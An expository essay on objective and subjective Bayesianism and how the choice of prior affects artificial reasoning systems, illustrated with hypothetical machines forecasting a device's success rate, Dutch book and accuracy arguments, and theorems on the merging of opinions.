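# Objective and Subjective Bayesianism: Choosing Priors for Artificial Reasoning Systems

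## What is a prior, and what do the two schools disagree about?

Bayesianism is a family of theories about reasoning under uncertainty. They all hold that beliefs come in degrees, that these degrees behave like probabilities, and that evidence changes them by a fixed calculation. The calculation starts from the prior, which is the probability distribution the reasoner holds before taking the evidence into account. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that is internally consistent. Objective Bayesians think further principles narrow the choice, ideally to a single distribution. Some of the core ideas go back to a 1763 paper by Thomas Bayes, but the dispute over priors took its present form in the twentieth century.

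### Credences and how evidence changes them

A credence is a degree of belief in a proposition, written as a number from 0 to 1. Someone who is 80 percent confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. Most Bayesians accept two norms for credences, according to *Bayesian Epistemology*, Hanti Lin's survey article in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

The first norm is that credences should obey the axioms of probability, and a reasoner whose credences do so is coherent. Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* states them as three axioms. Every probability lies between 0 and 1. The whole set of possible outcomes has probability 1. If two propositions cannot both be true, the probability that one or the other is true is the sum of their probabilities. A person with credence 0.75 in rain and 0.30 in no rain breaks these rules, because the two credences add up to 1.05 instead of 1. A bookmaker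 could sell that person a pair of bets that together lose money whether or not it rains.

The second norm, conditionalization, governs change. On learning some evidence E, and nothing else, the reasoner drops to zero the credence in every possibility that E rules out, then scales up the surviving credences by a common factor until they sum to 1 again. Ratios among the survivors stay as they were: a reasoner who was twice as confident in one of them as in another remains so. In symbols, the new credence in a hypothesis H is

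P(H | E) = P(H and E) / P(E),

where the vertical bar means "given" and P(E) must be greater than zero. Bayes's theorem rewrites the right-hand side in a form that is easier to use:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

P(H) is the prior credence in H. P(E | H), the probability of E given H, is the likelihood. The left side is the posterior. The denominator P(E) is the sum of likelihood times prior over H and all its rivals, and dividing by it makes the posteriors add up to 1.

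The Stanford article gives the example of a coin whose chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, and nobody knows which. If a reasoner starts with credence 0.5 in the first hypothesis and the coin lands heads, that credence becomes 0.4 × 0.5 / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.5), which is 0.4. If the reasoner had started at 0.9, the same toss would have led to about 0.86. These posteriors would serve as the priors for a second toss, so "prior" is always relative to some body of evidence. The two schools disagree about the distribution at the very start of an inquiry.

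For some questions, though not most, the choice of prior hardly affects the direction in which opinion should move. Einstein's general relativity entails that the Sun bends passing starlight, and Arthur Eddington's eclipse expeditions of 1919 observed the bending. When a hypothesis entails the evidence, its likelihood is 1, so the posterior is the prior divided by P(E). Credence in the hypothesis must therefore rise for anyone who gave it a prior above zero and was not already certain of the evidence.

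### Three machines and one device

Suppose three machines each watch a device run three times, and it succeeds every time. Each machine must give a probability that the fourth run will succeed. All three assume that the device has a fixed success rate θ between 0 and 1 and that the runs do not influence one another. They differ only in their priors over θ.

Machine A has a uniform prior, which spreads its credence evenly over all success rates θ from 0 to 1. The likelihood of three successes in three runs is θ³. Multiplying the prior by θ³ and rescaling gives a posterior density of 4θ³, which is concentrated at high rates. The probability of another success is the average of θ under this posterior, which is the integral of θ × 4θ³ from 0 to 1, or 4/5.

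Machine B has a prior that statisticians write as Beta(10,10), a hump centred on one half. The Beta family is convenient because updating it takes only addition: after s successes and f failures a Beta(a,b) prior becomes Beta(a+s, b+f), and the predicted probability of success is (a+s)/(a+b+s+f). For machine B this is 13/23, or about 0.57. (The uniform prior is Beta(1,1), and the same formula returns 4/5.)

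Machine C assigns probability 1 to a rate of exactly one half and zero to every other rate. Conditionalization multiplies each prior credence by a likelihood, so a credence of zero stays at zero however many successes the machine observes. Machine C therefore assigns probability 0.5 to success on the fourth run, and would assign the same probability to the next run after a thousand successes.

| Machine | Prior over the success rate | First run succeeds | First three runs all succeed | Fourth run succeeds, after three successes |
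|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Uniform | 1/2 | 1/4 | 4/5 |
| B | Beta(10,10) | 1/2 | 1/7 | 13/23 |
| C | Certain of one half | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/2 |

Before the first run the machines give identical forecasts, but their priors contain three different policies for learning from the results, so their later forecasts differ. An operator who relies on the device only when success is at least 75 percent probable would go ahead on machine A's later forecast but not on either of the others. All three machines are coherent and conditionalize without error, so a subjective Bayesian would not call any of them irrational, though he may well think machine C's probabilities are silly. An objective Bayesian would ask what information the machines were given about the device before they started, and holds that if they were given the same information, at most one of them has the right prior.

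This is a practical matter for anyone who builds a reasoning machine. *Prior Probabilities* (Jaynes, 1968) points out that once the data, the statistical model and the loss from each error are settled, only the prior is left to determine the choice among admissible decisions (those for which no alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some). Unlike a person, who brings opinions to a problem, a machine starts from whatever its design and training have put there, and its builder is responsible for that.

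### What "objective" means here

For Bayesians of every kind, probability measures something "in the head" and not "in the world", as Bandyopadhyay and Brittan (2010) put it in *Two Dogmas of Strong Objective Bayesianism*. An objective Bayesian is therefore not claiming that 4/5, or any other number, is a physical property of the device. The device could have a real success rate, or physical chance, of 0.95 while a perfectly rational machine assigns 4/5 after three runs. For this reason, Bandyopadhyay and Brittan find the labels "objective" and "subjective" misleading and would prefer to call the subjective school "personalist".

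Jaynes, a physicist and combative defender of the objective side, accepts the point and calls the same prior both subjective and objective. It is subjective because it describes a state of knowledge, which no experiment on the device could measure. He argues that it must also be objective, in the sense that it does not depend on the personality of whoever is using it. He is therefore interested in whether two reasoners with the same information may have different priors.

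Physical chance still matters because it constrains what credences should be. Roughly, under the Principal Principle, which David Lewis examined in a 1980 paper, a reasoner who knows that the chance of an event is c, and has no better information about the outcome, should have credence c in it. All three machines use this principle when they take θ³ as the likelihood of three successes. They therefore agree on the likelihood, but the principle doesn't determine the prior over θ, on which they differ.

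### The range of positions

The Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti and the American statistician L. J. Savage are at the subjective end. They held that rationality requires only that a prior be coherent. The Stanford article illustrates the disagreement with a die that looks symmetric and about which nothing else is known. A subjective Bayesian says that one *may* give each face a credence of 1/6, and an objective Bayesian says that one *ought* to. Subjective Bayesians allow this freedom because people come to a question with different background opinions, and it seems wrong to require them all to adopt the same opinion at once. On one version of the view, people don't choose their priors at all, because a prior is a mathematical description of the beliefs a person already has.

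Lopez-Wild broadly sides with the subjectivists in *Testing for Priors* but admits that this last version runs into trouble in practice. In some statistical problems, the unknown is an entire distribution that could have any shape. A prior over all such shapes has infinitely many parameters, and nobody has exact opinions about those. Statisticians therefore set a few parameters by judgment and use a standard construction, chosen largely for mathematical convenience, to set the rest. The resulting prior only partly represents their beliefs.

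Many Bayesians hold positions between requiring only coherence and requiring a unique prior. *The Principal Principle does not imply the Principle of Indifference* (2017) classifies Bayesians by the principles they accept. Radical subjectivists accept the probability axioms but reject the Principal Principle. De Finetti, for example, argued that statistical practice could do without it. Moderate subjectivists accept the Principal Principle but reject the principle of indifference, the rule that possibilities get equal probability when one has no reason to choose between them. Objective Bayesians accept both. Hawthorne and three co-authors argued in 2015 that the Principal Principle entails the principle of indifference, which would make the moderate position inconsistent. The 2017 paper denies the entailment.

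Other intermediate constraints are meant to exclude priors that prevent learning. One is Regularity, which forbids zero credence in anything logically consistent with the evidence. Machine C violates it, but so do machines A and B, because a continuous prior gives probability zero to each exact value of θ. Lin (2025) objects in *The Problem of the Priors, or Posteriors?* that Regularity would rule out the uniform distribution, one of the most common priors in statistics. Allowing infinitesimal credences, which are greater than zero but smaller than any positive real number, lets such priors satisfy Regularity, but a hypothesis can then start with a credence so low that no finite amount of evidence ever makes it likely.

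Lin prefers norms that apply to posteriors. Because conditionalization ties the posterior to the prior, a rule about which posteriors a reasoner must be able to reach also constrains its prior. His simplest example comes from the philosopher Abner Shimony, who proposed in 1970 that for each hypothesis under serious consideration, some possible evidence should raise its credence above one half. If the hypothesis is that the device's success rate is above 0.9, six successes in a row raise machine A's credence to 0.52. Machine B needs close to eighty to pass one half, and machine C never does. Shimony's norm therefore rejects machine C and allows the other two, which seems about right for a constraint of moderate strength. But the verdict depends on which hypotheses are on the serious list. Machine A would also have failed if the list had included "the rate is exactly one half".

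Objectivists also disagree among themselves, and Bandyopadhyay and Brittan divide them into four groups. The "strong" objectivists, Jaynes, Roger Rosenkrantz and Jon Williamson, hold that only one assignment of probabilities is rational given a body of background knowledge. The statistician José Bernardo is a "moderate" who derives a reference prior from the statistical model as a common standard for scientific reports, but lets each analyst keep a personal prior as well. A third group requires only that simpler hypotheses get higher priors. In fitting a curve to data, they might give the straight line 1/2, the quadratic 1/4, the cubic 1/8 and so on, though other declining series would also satisfy the rule. The fourth group, which includes John Maynard Keynes and the early Rudolf Carnap, treats probability as a logical relation between sentences, similar to proof but weaker. Carnap later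 gave up the hope that logic would single out one probability function.

Williamson's position has also changed. He now builds his account on three norms, listed on the University of Kent's *Objective Bayesianism* page: degrees of belief should be probabilities, they should fit whatever the evidence establishes about chances, and they should otherwise be equivocal, coming near 0 or 1 only where the first two norms force them to. Bandyopadhyay and Brittan based their account of him on a 2005 book, in which two agents with the same background knowledge must adopt the same probabilities. In his later book, by his own description as quoted in the MAA review, evidence does not always fully determine the probabilities, and updating does not use conditionalization. So commitment to a unique prior is the ideal of objective Bayesianism and its best-known form, but some of its leading defenders do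 not require one. *Invariant Equivocation*, a paper about a disagreement among objective Bayesians, still presents objective Bayesianism as a minority view.

### The same information, the same prior

Jaynes's case for the strong position rests on the requirement that two problems with the same prior information should have the same prior probabilities. He thought this "psychologically impossible to quarrel with" and conceded that it might look too trivial to have any content. Savage disagreed. By Jaynes's account, Savage held that two people with the same relevant information could both be reasonable in assigning different priors. Jaynes replied that a theory that permits this belongs to psychology and has no place in applied statistics.

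The requirement allows for expertise. Jaynes's example is a competent engineer who judges a machine's reliability from calculations of stress and wear, and Jaynes considers this judgment as good as anything one could learn from a random experiment. The analysis should use the facts behind the judgment. Machine B's Beta(10,10) prior is the posterior that machine A would have reached after observing nine successes and nine failures. If machine B did observe eighteen such runs of the device earlier, it had more information than machine A, and Jaynes does not object to their disagreement. Even machine C's prior could be acceptable if its builders knew that the device works by tossing a fair coin. The machines violate the requirement only if they had the same information and their priors still differ.

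This requirement alone does not determine which prior is correct. A rule that assigned Beta(10,10) to every uninformed machine would satisfy it. Jaynes needed further principles to turn information into probabilities. His main one was to choose the distribution with the greatest entropy, a measure of uncertainty, from those consistent with what is known.

Bandyopadhyay and Brittan object at an earlier point, arguing that strong objectivists have no account of "same background information" that does not beg the question. This is a serious worry. Suppose the builders of machines A and B read the same specification sheet, but one of them has a general sense, from years of work with other equipment, that new devices tend to be mediocre. If that sense counts as information, the two builders were never in the same position and the requirement does not apply to them. A subjectivist can say this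 about nearly every real disagreement, in which case the requirement, though true, would seldom settle anything. Jaynes would ask for the facts from those years of work and put them into the calculation. That is good advice when the facts can be recovered, but experienced people often cannot produce them. A machine's inputs are at least on record, so it is easier to establish that two machines have been given the same information than that two engineers have.

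## Why does coherence leave the prior open?

Coherence is the only requirement that every subjective Bayesian places on a prior. There are good arguments for it, but they all concern how a reasoner's credences fit together, so two reasoners can both be coherent and still disagree about almost everything.

### The Dutch book

The best-known argument for coherence is about betting and goes back to *Truth and Probability* (Ramsey, 1931). Imagine a ticket that pays $1 if some claim is true and nothing if it is false. A reasoner with credence 0.6 in the claim regards 60 cents as a fair price for the ticket and will buy or sell at that price. If it also has credence 0.6 in the claim's denial, a bookmaker can sell it a ticket on each for $1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays, so the reasoner gets $1 back and loses 20 cents whether or not the claim is true. If both credences were 0.4, the bookmaker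 could instead buy the two tickets for 80 cents and collect $1. A set of bets that loses money in every possible case is called a Dutch book.

An agent can avoid a sure loss only if its two credences add up to 1, and a bookmaker can use similar bets to exploit violations of the other axioms of probability. By a converse theorem, coherent credences never expose anyone to a Dutch book of this kind. Credences of 0.6 and 0.4 are therefore safe, but so are 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.999 and 0.001, and coherence alone can't settle which pair to choose.

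David Lewis extended the argument to changes of credence, and Paul Teller published a version in 1973. Before any runs, machine A (the one with the uniform prior) gives the first run a 1/2 probability of success, and the second run 2/3 given that the first succeeds. Suppose it is set to move to 1/2 after a first success, instead of the 2/3 that conditionalizing requires. The bookmaker sells it a ticket on the second run for 66.7 cents, with a refund if the first run fails. He also makes an even bet of 8.3 cents with the machine, which the machine wins if the first run succeeds. If the first run fails, the machine gets its refund and loses the 8.3 cents. If the first run succeeds, the machine wins 8.3 cents but now values its ticket at only 50 cents and sells it back at that price, so it again loses 8.3 cents overall. Conditionalizing would have prevented the loss.

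The losses in these examples follow from the credences alone. Machine C, which is certain that the success rate is one half, will still accept even bets against success after a thousand successes, and will very probably lose them. But the next run might fail, so the loss is not guaranteed and the bets are not a Dutch book.

### Preference, consistency and accuracy

A reasoner could avoid the bookmaker by refusing to bet. Savage's representation theorem, from his 1954 book *The Foundations of Statistics*, therefore starts from preferences among options of any kind. His axioms include transitivity (whoever prefers X to Y and Y to Z prefers X to Z) and the sure-thing principle. Under the sure-thing principle, someone who would prefer X to Y if they knew the device worked, and also if they knew it failed, should prefer X when they don't know which is true. Savage proved that an agent whose preferences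 satisfy all the axioms acts as if maximizing expected utility under exactly one probability distribution.

Ramsey had already proved a theorem of this type, as de Canson (2025) points out in *Bayesianism and the Inferential Solution to Hume's Problem*. Ramsey started his scale of belief with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth does not in itself matter to the agent. If she is indifferent between getting a prize if the proposition is true and getting the same prize if it is false, her credence in it is one half.

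Savage's theorem recovers exactly one distribution from each agent's existing preferences, but this uniqueness does not establish objective Bayesianism. Suppose that after three successes, machines A and B can choose either $100 if the fourth run succeeds or $100 if a lottery with a known 70 percent chance comes up. Machine A has a credence of 4/5 in success and bets on the device, while machine B has a credence of about 0.57 and takes the lottery. Both can satisfy all of Savage's axioms, and the theorem returns a different distribution for each.

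In 1946 the American physicist Richard Cox argued for the rules of probability without appealing to money or preferences. He assumed that the plausibility of a claim is a real number, that it determines the plausibility of the claim's denial, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on that of A and that of B given A. If two correct ways of calculating a plausibility must give the same answer, then (under some technical conditions) the numbers can be rescaled to obey the rules of probability. Jaynes later based this approach on three desiderata, which *The Next Swan*, an essay on Ramsey's theory of induction, contrasts with Ramsey's betting argument. One part of Jaynes's consistency requirement, his principle of "same information, same prior", does constrain priors, but the derivation of the probability rules does not need it. Without that principle, Cox's theorem accepts any coherent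 prior.

The accuracy argument, which the philosopher James Joyce developed in 1998, treats credences as estimates of truth values, which are 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one. One common penalty for inaccuracy is the squared distance between the credence and the truth value. Credences of 0.6 in a claim and 0.6 in its denial have a total penalty of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether the claim is true or false, while credences of 0.5 and 0.5 have a penalty of 0.50 either way. A reasoner can therefore tell that the incoherent pair is worse without any evidence about the claim. For every incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate in every possible case, but no set is more accurate than a coherent one in every case. Credences of 0.9 and 0.1 are also coherent, and their penalty is 0.02 if the claim is true and 1.62 if it is false. Choosing between them and 0.5 and 0.5 on grounds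 of accuracy therefore requires at least an opinion about whether the claim is true.

### Reasoning against experience

In *On Cox's theorem and probabilistic induction*, Sempere (2022) bases a defence of induction on Cox's theorem, which he takes to show that any reasonable view of probability is Bayesian. Even if he is right about the theorem, a reasonable machine need not expect the future to resemble the past. Hypotheses that predicted the observed events gain credence, but they may also predict that things are about to change.

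The essay *Inductive Bias* by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, uses an urn that holds five red and five white balls. Suppose a machine models its data as draws from this urn without replacement. Each red draw leaves fewer red balls, so the probability of red falls from 5/10 on the first draw to 4/9 after one red, 3/8 after two and 2/7 after three. The machine conditionalizes perfectly. Its prior gives three reds in a row a probability of 5/10 × 4/9 × 3/8 = 1/12 and four in a row a probability of 1/42, so the probability of a fourth red after three is (1/42) ÷ (1/12) = 2/7.

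If there really is such an urn, these are the right numbers. But if the machine applies the same prior to the runs of a new device, with red for success, each success lowers the probability it assigns to the next one, and none of the four arguments above rules this out. After five successes, it assigns probability zero to a sixth. If the sixth run succeeds, conditionalization can't give the machine new probabilities, because the formula would divide by zero.

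The first three machines could not behave like this because they assumed that the device has a fixed success rate. Under that assumption, a success can only move credence towards higher rates or, as with machine C, leave it unchanged. De Finetti proved that a reasoner behaves as if there were a fixed unknown rate whenever it considers the order of the results irrelevant, no matter how long the sequence gets. The urn machine also ignores order, but its model stops at ten draws. Coherence does not require this indifference to order, which de Finetti regarded as an opinion that someone may or may not hold.

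In a sequel, *Priors as Mathematical Objects*, Yudkowsky shows how to turn a rule for predicting the next observation into a prior over whole sequences by multiplying the successive predictions. Machine A uses Laplace's rule of succession, which gives red a probability of (R+1)/(R+W+2) after R red and W white balls. The sequence red, white, white, red, red therefore has a probability of 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/2 × 2/5 × 1/2, or 1/60. The construction works for any rule whose predictions at each step are probabilities. In the discussion below the essay, a reader's program includes another coherent prior, the mirror image of Laplace's rule, which gives red the probability that Laplace's rule gives white.

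| Reds so far, with no whites | Urn of five and five | Laplace's rule | Mirror image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 4/9 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/7 | 4/5 | 1/5 |
| 5 | 0 | 6/7 | 1/7 |

All three columns start at one half, so the first forecast does not distinguish them. Yudkowsky concludes that Bayesian updating guarantees a kind of consistency but not correctness, just as several maps of a city can agree with one another and all be wrong.

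### Why subjectivists accept this

Ramsey distinguished a "lesser logic" of consistency from a "larger logic" of truth. The laws of probability belong to the lesser logic. Like the rules of deduction, they determine which beliefs are consistent with each other, but not which beliefs a reasoner should start with. Ramsey thought that working back from a person's present opinions would lead to a prior produced by natural selection, with a general tendency to favour simpler alternatives. But it seemed to him meaningless to ask whether that prior, or any other set of initial degrees of belief, was logically justified.

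De Finetti held that a probability is always somebody's opinion, with no correct value for the opinion to miss. Savage tolerated honest disagreement for the same reason. If two coherent people have the same facts but different credences, the difference does not show that either is wrong, and demanding that one of them give way would require a reason beyond coherence. Pettigrew (2022), in *Priors that Allow You to Learn Inductively*, reaches a similar position with some reluctance. He considers priors that do not learn from experience, such as the uniform prior over sequences, and concludes that rationality must permit them, however little we like the consequences. His own earlier theory had required such priors.

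The philosopher Colin Howson made the most ambitious use of this tolerance in *Hume's Problem* (2000), where he compared a prior to the premises of a deductive argument. A deductive argument can be valid even if nobody has justified its premises. Similarly, Howson held that conditionalization solves the problem of induction, the problem of explaining what, if anything, makes it reasonable to infer the unobserved from the observed. The solution is relative to the reasoner's inductive assumptions, which are contained in the prior. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, calls the idea of a conditional justification the "Bayesian establishment view" and adds that the assumptions must be restrictive, so that they suit some circumstances and not others. The urn machine's assumptions, for example, suit an urn but would be very bad for most devices.

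De Canson argues that this solution fails on its own terms. She uses Christopher Meacham's distinction between two readings of conditionalization. On the wide-scope reading, a reasoner ought to avoid the combination of having prior p, learning E, and then adopting anything other than p conditional on E. The Dutch book argument for conditionalization supports this reading, but it doesn't imply that a machine with a particular prior ought to adopt any particular posterior. Howson needs the narrow-scope reading, on which a reasoner that has prior p and learns E ought to adopt p conditional on E, whether or not p was justified.

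De Canson asks why anyone should update their prior by conditionalization. The rule is conservative because it rules out the possibilities that the evidence contradicts and preserves the relative probabilities of the rest. Keeping as much of a prior as possible makes sense only if the prior is worth keeping, and there is no evident reason to keep one that is mere prejudice. The same difficulty appears in the main argument for the narrow-scope reading, by Hilary Greaves and David Wallace, who show that conditionalizing gives the posterior with the best expected accuracy. That expectation is calculated using the prior, so if the prior has no authority, the posterior gains none from it.

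This seems right as a criticism of the claim that conditionalization justifies induction. The urn machine's only justification for giving 2/7 to another red is that the 2/7 was already in its prior. But the criticism doesn't refute the more modest claim that a reasoner who stands by its prior is committed to certain conclusions when the evidence comes in. Howson may also have wanted less than de Canson's reconstruction requires. She says that it goes beyond his text, and Sterkenburg notes that Howson did not count conditionalization among the core principles of Bayesianism. But without some rule of that kind, it is hard to see what his logic of induction would consist of.

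According to De Canson, a Bayesian can respond either by explaining which priors deserve endorsement or by no longer treating conditionalization as the logic of induction. Ramsey took the second option and judged habits of inference by how often they lead to true beliefs.

### Adding constraints

Some subjectivists do place a few limits on which priors deserve endorsement. The mildest is Regularity, which forbids zero credence in live possibilities. It rules out the urn machine, which gives probability zero to six reds in a row. It does not rule out the mirror image of Laplace's rule, which gives every finite sequence some positive probability but, like the urn machine, lowers the probability of an outcome each time it occurs.

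Another addition is Lewis's Principal Principle. In symbols,

P(A | the chance of A is c, and E) = c,

where E is any admissible evidence, meaning roughly that it has no bearing on A except through A's chance. For a coin whose chance of heads is known, a record of earlier tosses is admissible and should make no difference to the credence. A video of the toss itself would be inadmissible. The principle has its own difficulties. Gordon Belot's *Unprincipled* finds many obstacles to combining it with reductionist theories of chance, such as Lewis's own, on which the chances are nothing over and above the pattern of events.

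Even if the principle is sound, it only narrows the options when a reasoner does not know the chance. The reasoner's credence in A must then be an average of the possible chances, weighted by its credence in each. For the coin whose chance of heads is either 0.4 or 0.6, the principle limits the credence in heads to the range from 0.4 to 0.6, and Regularity rules out the two endpoints. Any number in between is still allowed, because nothing has fixed the weights.

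When the chance could be anything from 0 to 1, the two constraints restrict the choice of prior even less. All the Beta priors in the earlier example satisfy both, since they get their likelihoods from the Principal Principle and give some credence to every interval of success rates. Yet for any probability strictly between 0 and 1, one of these priors assigns exactly that probability to another success after three straight successes. Beta(1,396), for example, gives it a probability of 4/400, or 1 percent. Further evidence would tend to bring these forecasts together, but the constraints set no limit on how long this takes.

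### Priors that nobody has

In Lopez-Wild's example, a statistician faces an unknown distribution that could have any shape, and she is uncertain which prior represents her own beliefs. The subjectivist's last reply, that people already have their priors, fails in this case because subjectivists can only tell her to use the prior she has, which doesn't help her work out what it is.

His remedy is to ask for a kind of judgment that people can make. He imagines a student in a laboratory who tests coins of irregular shape, made of a material she does not recognise. She can't say how probable each sequence of tosses is. But she can say that twelve tosses alternating perfectly between heads and tails would surprise her, as would eight heads in a row. She doesn't think these results impossible, only very odd. The method has three steps:

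1. Write a procedure that lists surprising sequences in stages, where each stage is at least as strict as the one before. The procedure must be one that a computer could carry out, and its first stage must leave some sequences off the list.
2. Find the compatible priors, which are those that give the sequences on stage n of the list a total probability of at most 1/2ⁿ. That is one half at the first stage, a quarter at the second and less than a thousandth at the tenth.
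3. Choose a prior from this set, or combine several.

The definition comes from the theory of algorithmic randomness, where computable tests of this form define when an infinite sequence is typical of a given probability distribution.

Lopez-Wild proves that at least one compatible prior always exists and that a computer can calculate its probabilities to any desired precision. The student's judgments of surprise can therefore always be satisfied. He also proves that the set of compatible priors is computationally simple, in the sense that a program working through the list can rule out incompatible priors one after another, and any prior it never rules out is compatible. However, the existence proof uses a rather drastic prior, which gives probability zero to everything on the first stage of the list, although the student called those sequences odd, not impossible. Many lists also have less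 drastic compatible priors, but compatibility alone is no reason to prefer them.

Machines can also all be compatible and still disagree as much as they did originally. Suppose someone watching the device would be surprised if it began with a long unbroken run of successes or of failures, and lists runs of 3, 7, 15 and so on, with each length one more than double the last. Machine A gives the run of 3 a probability of exactly 1/2, the run of 7 a probability of 1/4 and the run of 15 a probability of 1/8, so it is compatible. Machines B and C give these runs even lower probabilities, so they are compatible too, as is the mirror image of Laplace's rule. After three successes, these four give a success on the next trial probabilities of 4/5, 13/23, 1/2 and 1/5 respectively. A more detailed list would exclude some of them, but the person would need more detailed expectations to write it.

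Lopez-Wild recommends that someone who cannot decide among compatible priors use a mixture, which is a weighted average of them. Each prior with a positive weight assigns probability 1 to the mixture's opinions converging to its own as the data accumulate. He also proves that the sequences typical of the mixture are exactly those typical of at least one of its components. But the weights are themselves a prior over priors. Lopez-Wild suggests taking them from one's own credences or from maximum entropy, or running a second test of surprise at this higher level. He admits that choosing the weights revives the standard dispute between subjective and objective Bayesians.

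## Does evidence make the choice of prior unimportant?

The standard subjective Bayesian reply to the charge that people may believe anything they like is that those who start from different priors will come to agree if they keep learning from the same evidence, so their starting points matter little. Ward Edwards, Harold Lindman and Savage wrote in 1963 that this merging of opinions is one reason why people call empirical research objective. In 1966 the philosopher Patrick Suppes held that the exact form of the prior "is not a crucial matter", because a well-designed experiment will swamp the differences. In *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, Nielsen and Stewart quote both claims and argue that they are overstated.

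### Four hundred runs of the device

Suppose the three machines keep observing the device until it has succeeded in 300 of 400 runs. Machine A, which began with the uniform prior, now assigns the next run a success probability of 301/402, or 0.749. Machine B, which began with a prior peaked around one half, assigns it 310/420, or 0.738. The forecasts of A and B were 0.23 apart after three runs and are now 0.01 apart, while Machine C's forecast is still 0.5.

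Machines A and B agree because their priors carry only as much weight as two and twenty earlier runs, respectively, and the 400 real runs outweigh both. They agree less well on finer questions. For example, machine A assigns a probability of about 60 percent to the device's long-run success rate being above 0.744, while machine B assigns about 40 percent. On any other question about the device's future, their probabilities differ by at most a little more than these 20 percentage points.

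### The merging theorem

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved the best-known general result in 1962. Let P and Q be two priors over infinite sequences of observations. The distance between them is the largest gap between their probabilities for any event X:

d(P, Q) = sup |P(X) − Q(X)|.

It is 0 if they agree about everything, and 1 if one of them is certain of something to which the other gives probability zero. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if P gives probability zero to everything that Q does, so that Q(X) = 0 implies P(X) = 0. The theorem says that if P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, then with P-probability 1,

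d( P(· | x₁, …, xₙ), Q(· | x₁, …, xₙ) ) → 0 as n → ∞,

where x₁, …, xₙ are the first n observations. In words, P is certain that shared evidence will eventually bring its opinions and Q's together on every question about the sequence.

QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture, sets out the proof. It tracks the ratio of the probabilities that P and Q gave to the data so far. Absolute continuity ensures that, with P-probability 1, this ratio settles at a positive finite number. Once it has settled, new data must be about equally probable under both priors, so their forecasts are nearly the same. For machines A and B, on a sequence with a long-run success rate of 0.75, the ratio settles near 3.8.

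The condition concerns only which claims get probability zero. Nielsen and Stewart point out that it allows credences of 0.99 and 0.01 in the same claim, but not credences of 0.000001 and 0. Machines A and B satisfy it in both directions, because each spreads its credence over all the rates between 0 and 1. Machine C is certain that the long-run frequency of success will be exactly one half, but A and B give that frequency probability zero. Machine C's distance from each of them is therefore 1 before the first run and stays at 1 whatever the device does.

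### Certain by whose lights?

Mathematicians usually shorten "with probability 1" to "almost surely", which makes it easy to forget that this probability is calculated from P. The theorem allows exceptions that have a total probability of zero under P. If P is badly wrong about the world, the actual sequence may be one of these exceptions.

This happens even in simple cases. Suppose the device's true success rate is 0.65. Its long-run frequency of success will then be 0.65, and machines A and B both gave that exact frequency probability zero. As QuantEcon notes for a coin with this bias, the Blackwell–Dubins theorem does not cover such a sequence. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem does. At any fixed rate p between 0 and 1, both posteriors approach the same bell curve, centred on the observed frequency with variance p(1 − p)/n. *On the Uniform Consistency of Bayes Estimates for Multinomial Probabilities*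 (1990) gives a stronger guarantee for a die with any finite number of sides. If several Bayesians all give enough prior probability to every reasonable region of possible chances, their posteriors concentrate near the observed frequencies on every sequence of throws. The worry about "almost surely" therefore matters little in practice for problems as simple as the device.

A newer version of the merging theorem doesn't rely on anyone being certain. According to *Convergence of opinions* (2023), if two forecasters' predictions fail to converge, successful betting can discredit at least one of them. In the 400 runs above, it would discredit machine C. A gambler who started with $1, took even odds from machine C on every run and used machine A's forecasts to size each bet would end up with more than $10²¹.

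### When one prior rules out what another allows

The builders of a fourth machine, D, suspect that the device works by tossing a fair coin. They give D a prior that puts probability one half on a rate of exactly one half and spreads the other half evenly over all rates. This is an equal mixture of machine A's prior and machine C's. It looks reasonable, but it is not absolutely continuous with respect to machine A's prior, because machine A gives probability zero to a long-run frequency of exactly one half.

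Nielsen and Stewart prove what follows in such cases. Relative to any prior Q, a prior P splits into two parts,

P = δPₐ + (1 − δ)Pₛ,

where Pₐ is absolutely continuous with respect to Q, and Pₛ is certain of something to which Q gives probability zero. Assume that Q never gives probability zero to a finite stretch of data that P allows, and that the evidence would eventually settle every question at issue. P must then give probability δ to the distance between the two shrinking to 0, and probability 1 − δ to its growing to 1. It gives no probability to anything in between, such as a distance that settles at 0.6 or swings back and forth for ever. If P is not absolutely continuous with respect to Q, δ is less than 1, so P must take seriously the prospect that shared evidence will end in maximal disagreement.

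For machine D relative to machine A, δ is one half. Machine D therefore gives even odds to agreement and to maximal disagreement, while machine A is certain that the two will agree. If the device's rate is in fact one half, machine D will become almost certain of that exact rate, while machine A will still give it probability zero. But both will forecast the next run at close to 0.5, so no operator would notice the difference. *Compatible Measures and Merging* studies this weaker agreement, which covers only the near future, and finds many cases of it without absolute continuity.

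In the comparison with machine C, δ is again one half for machine D. But if the device succeeds three times in four, machine D's forecast will move to about 0.75 while machine C's stays at 0.5, and anyone who relies on machine C will keep making bad decisions. "Maximal disagreement" can therefore have no practical effect or lead to bad decisions, and the theorem does not distinguish between these cases.

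Nielsen and Stewart ask which prior everyone's should be absolutely continuous with respect to, if rationality requires absolute continuity. When the unknown is a continuous quantity, no single prior can play that role for all the others. The philosopher John Earman suggested that shared decisions about what gets probability zero may help to define a scientific community, but then the members' agreement on this follows from the definition and is not a finding about scientists. This seems a fair objection to the claim that coherence and conditionalization lead to consensus by themselves. It has less force against a builder who mixes several priors in advance, as Lopez-Wild recommends, because a mixture gives probability zero only to what all its components rule out.

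### Problems with infinitely many unknowns

The device has one unknown, its success rate, while the unknown for Lopez-Wild's statistician was a whole distribution that could have any shape. *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1986) explains that in problems like hers, a Bayesian can become more and more certain of a wrong answer.

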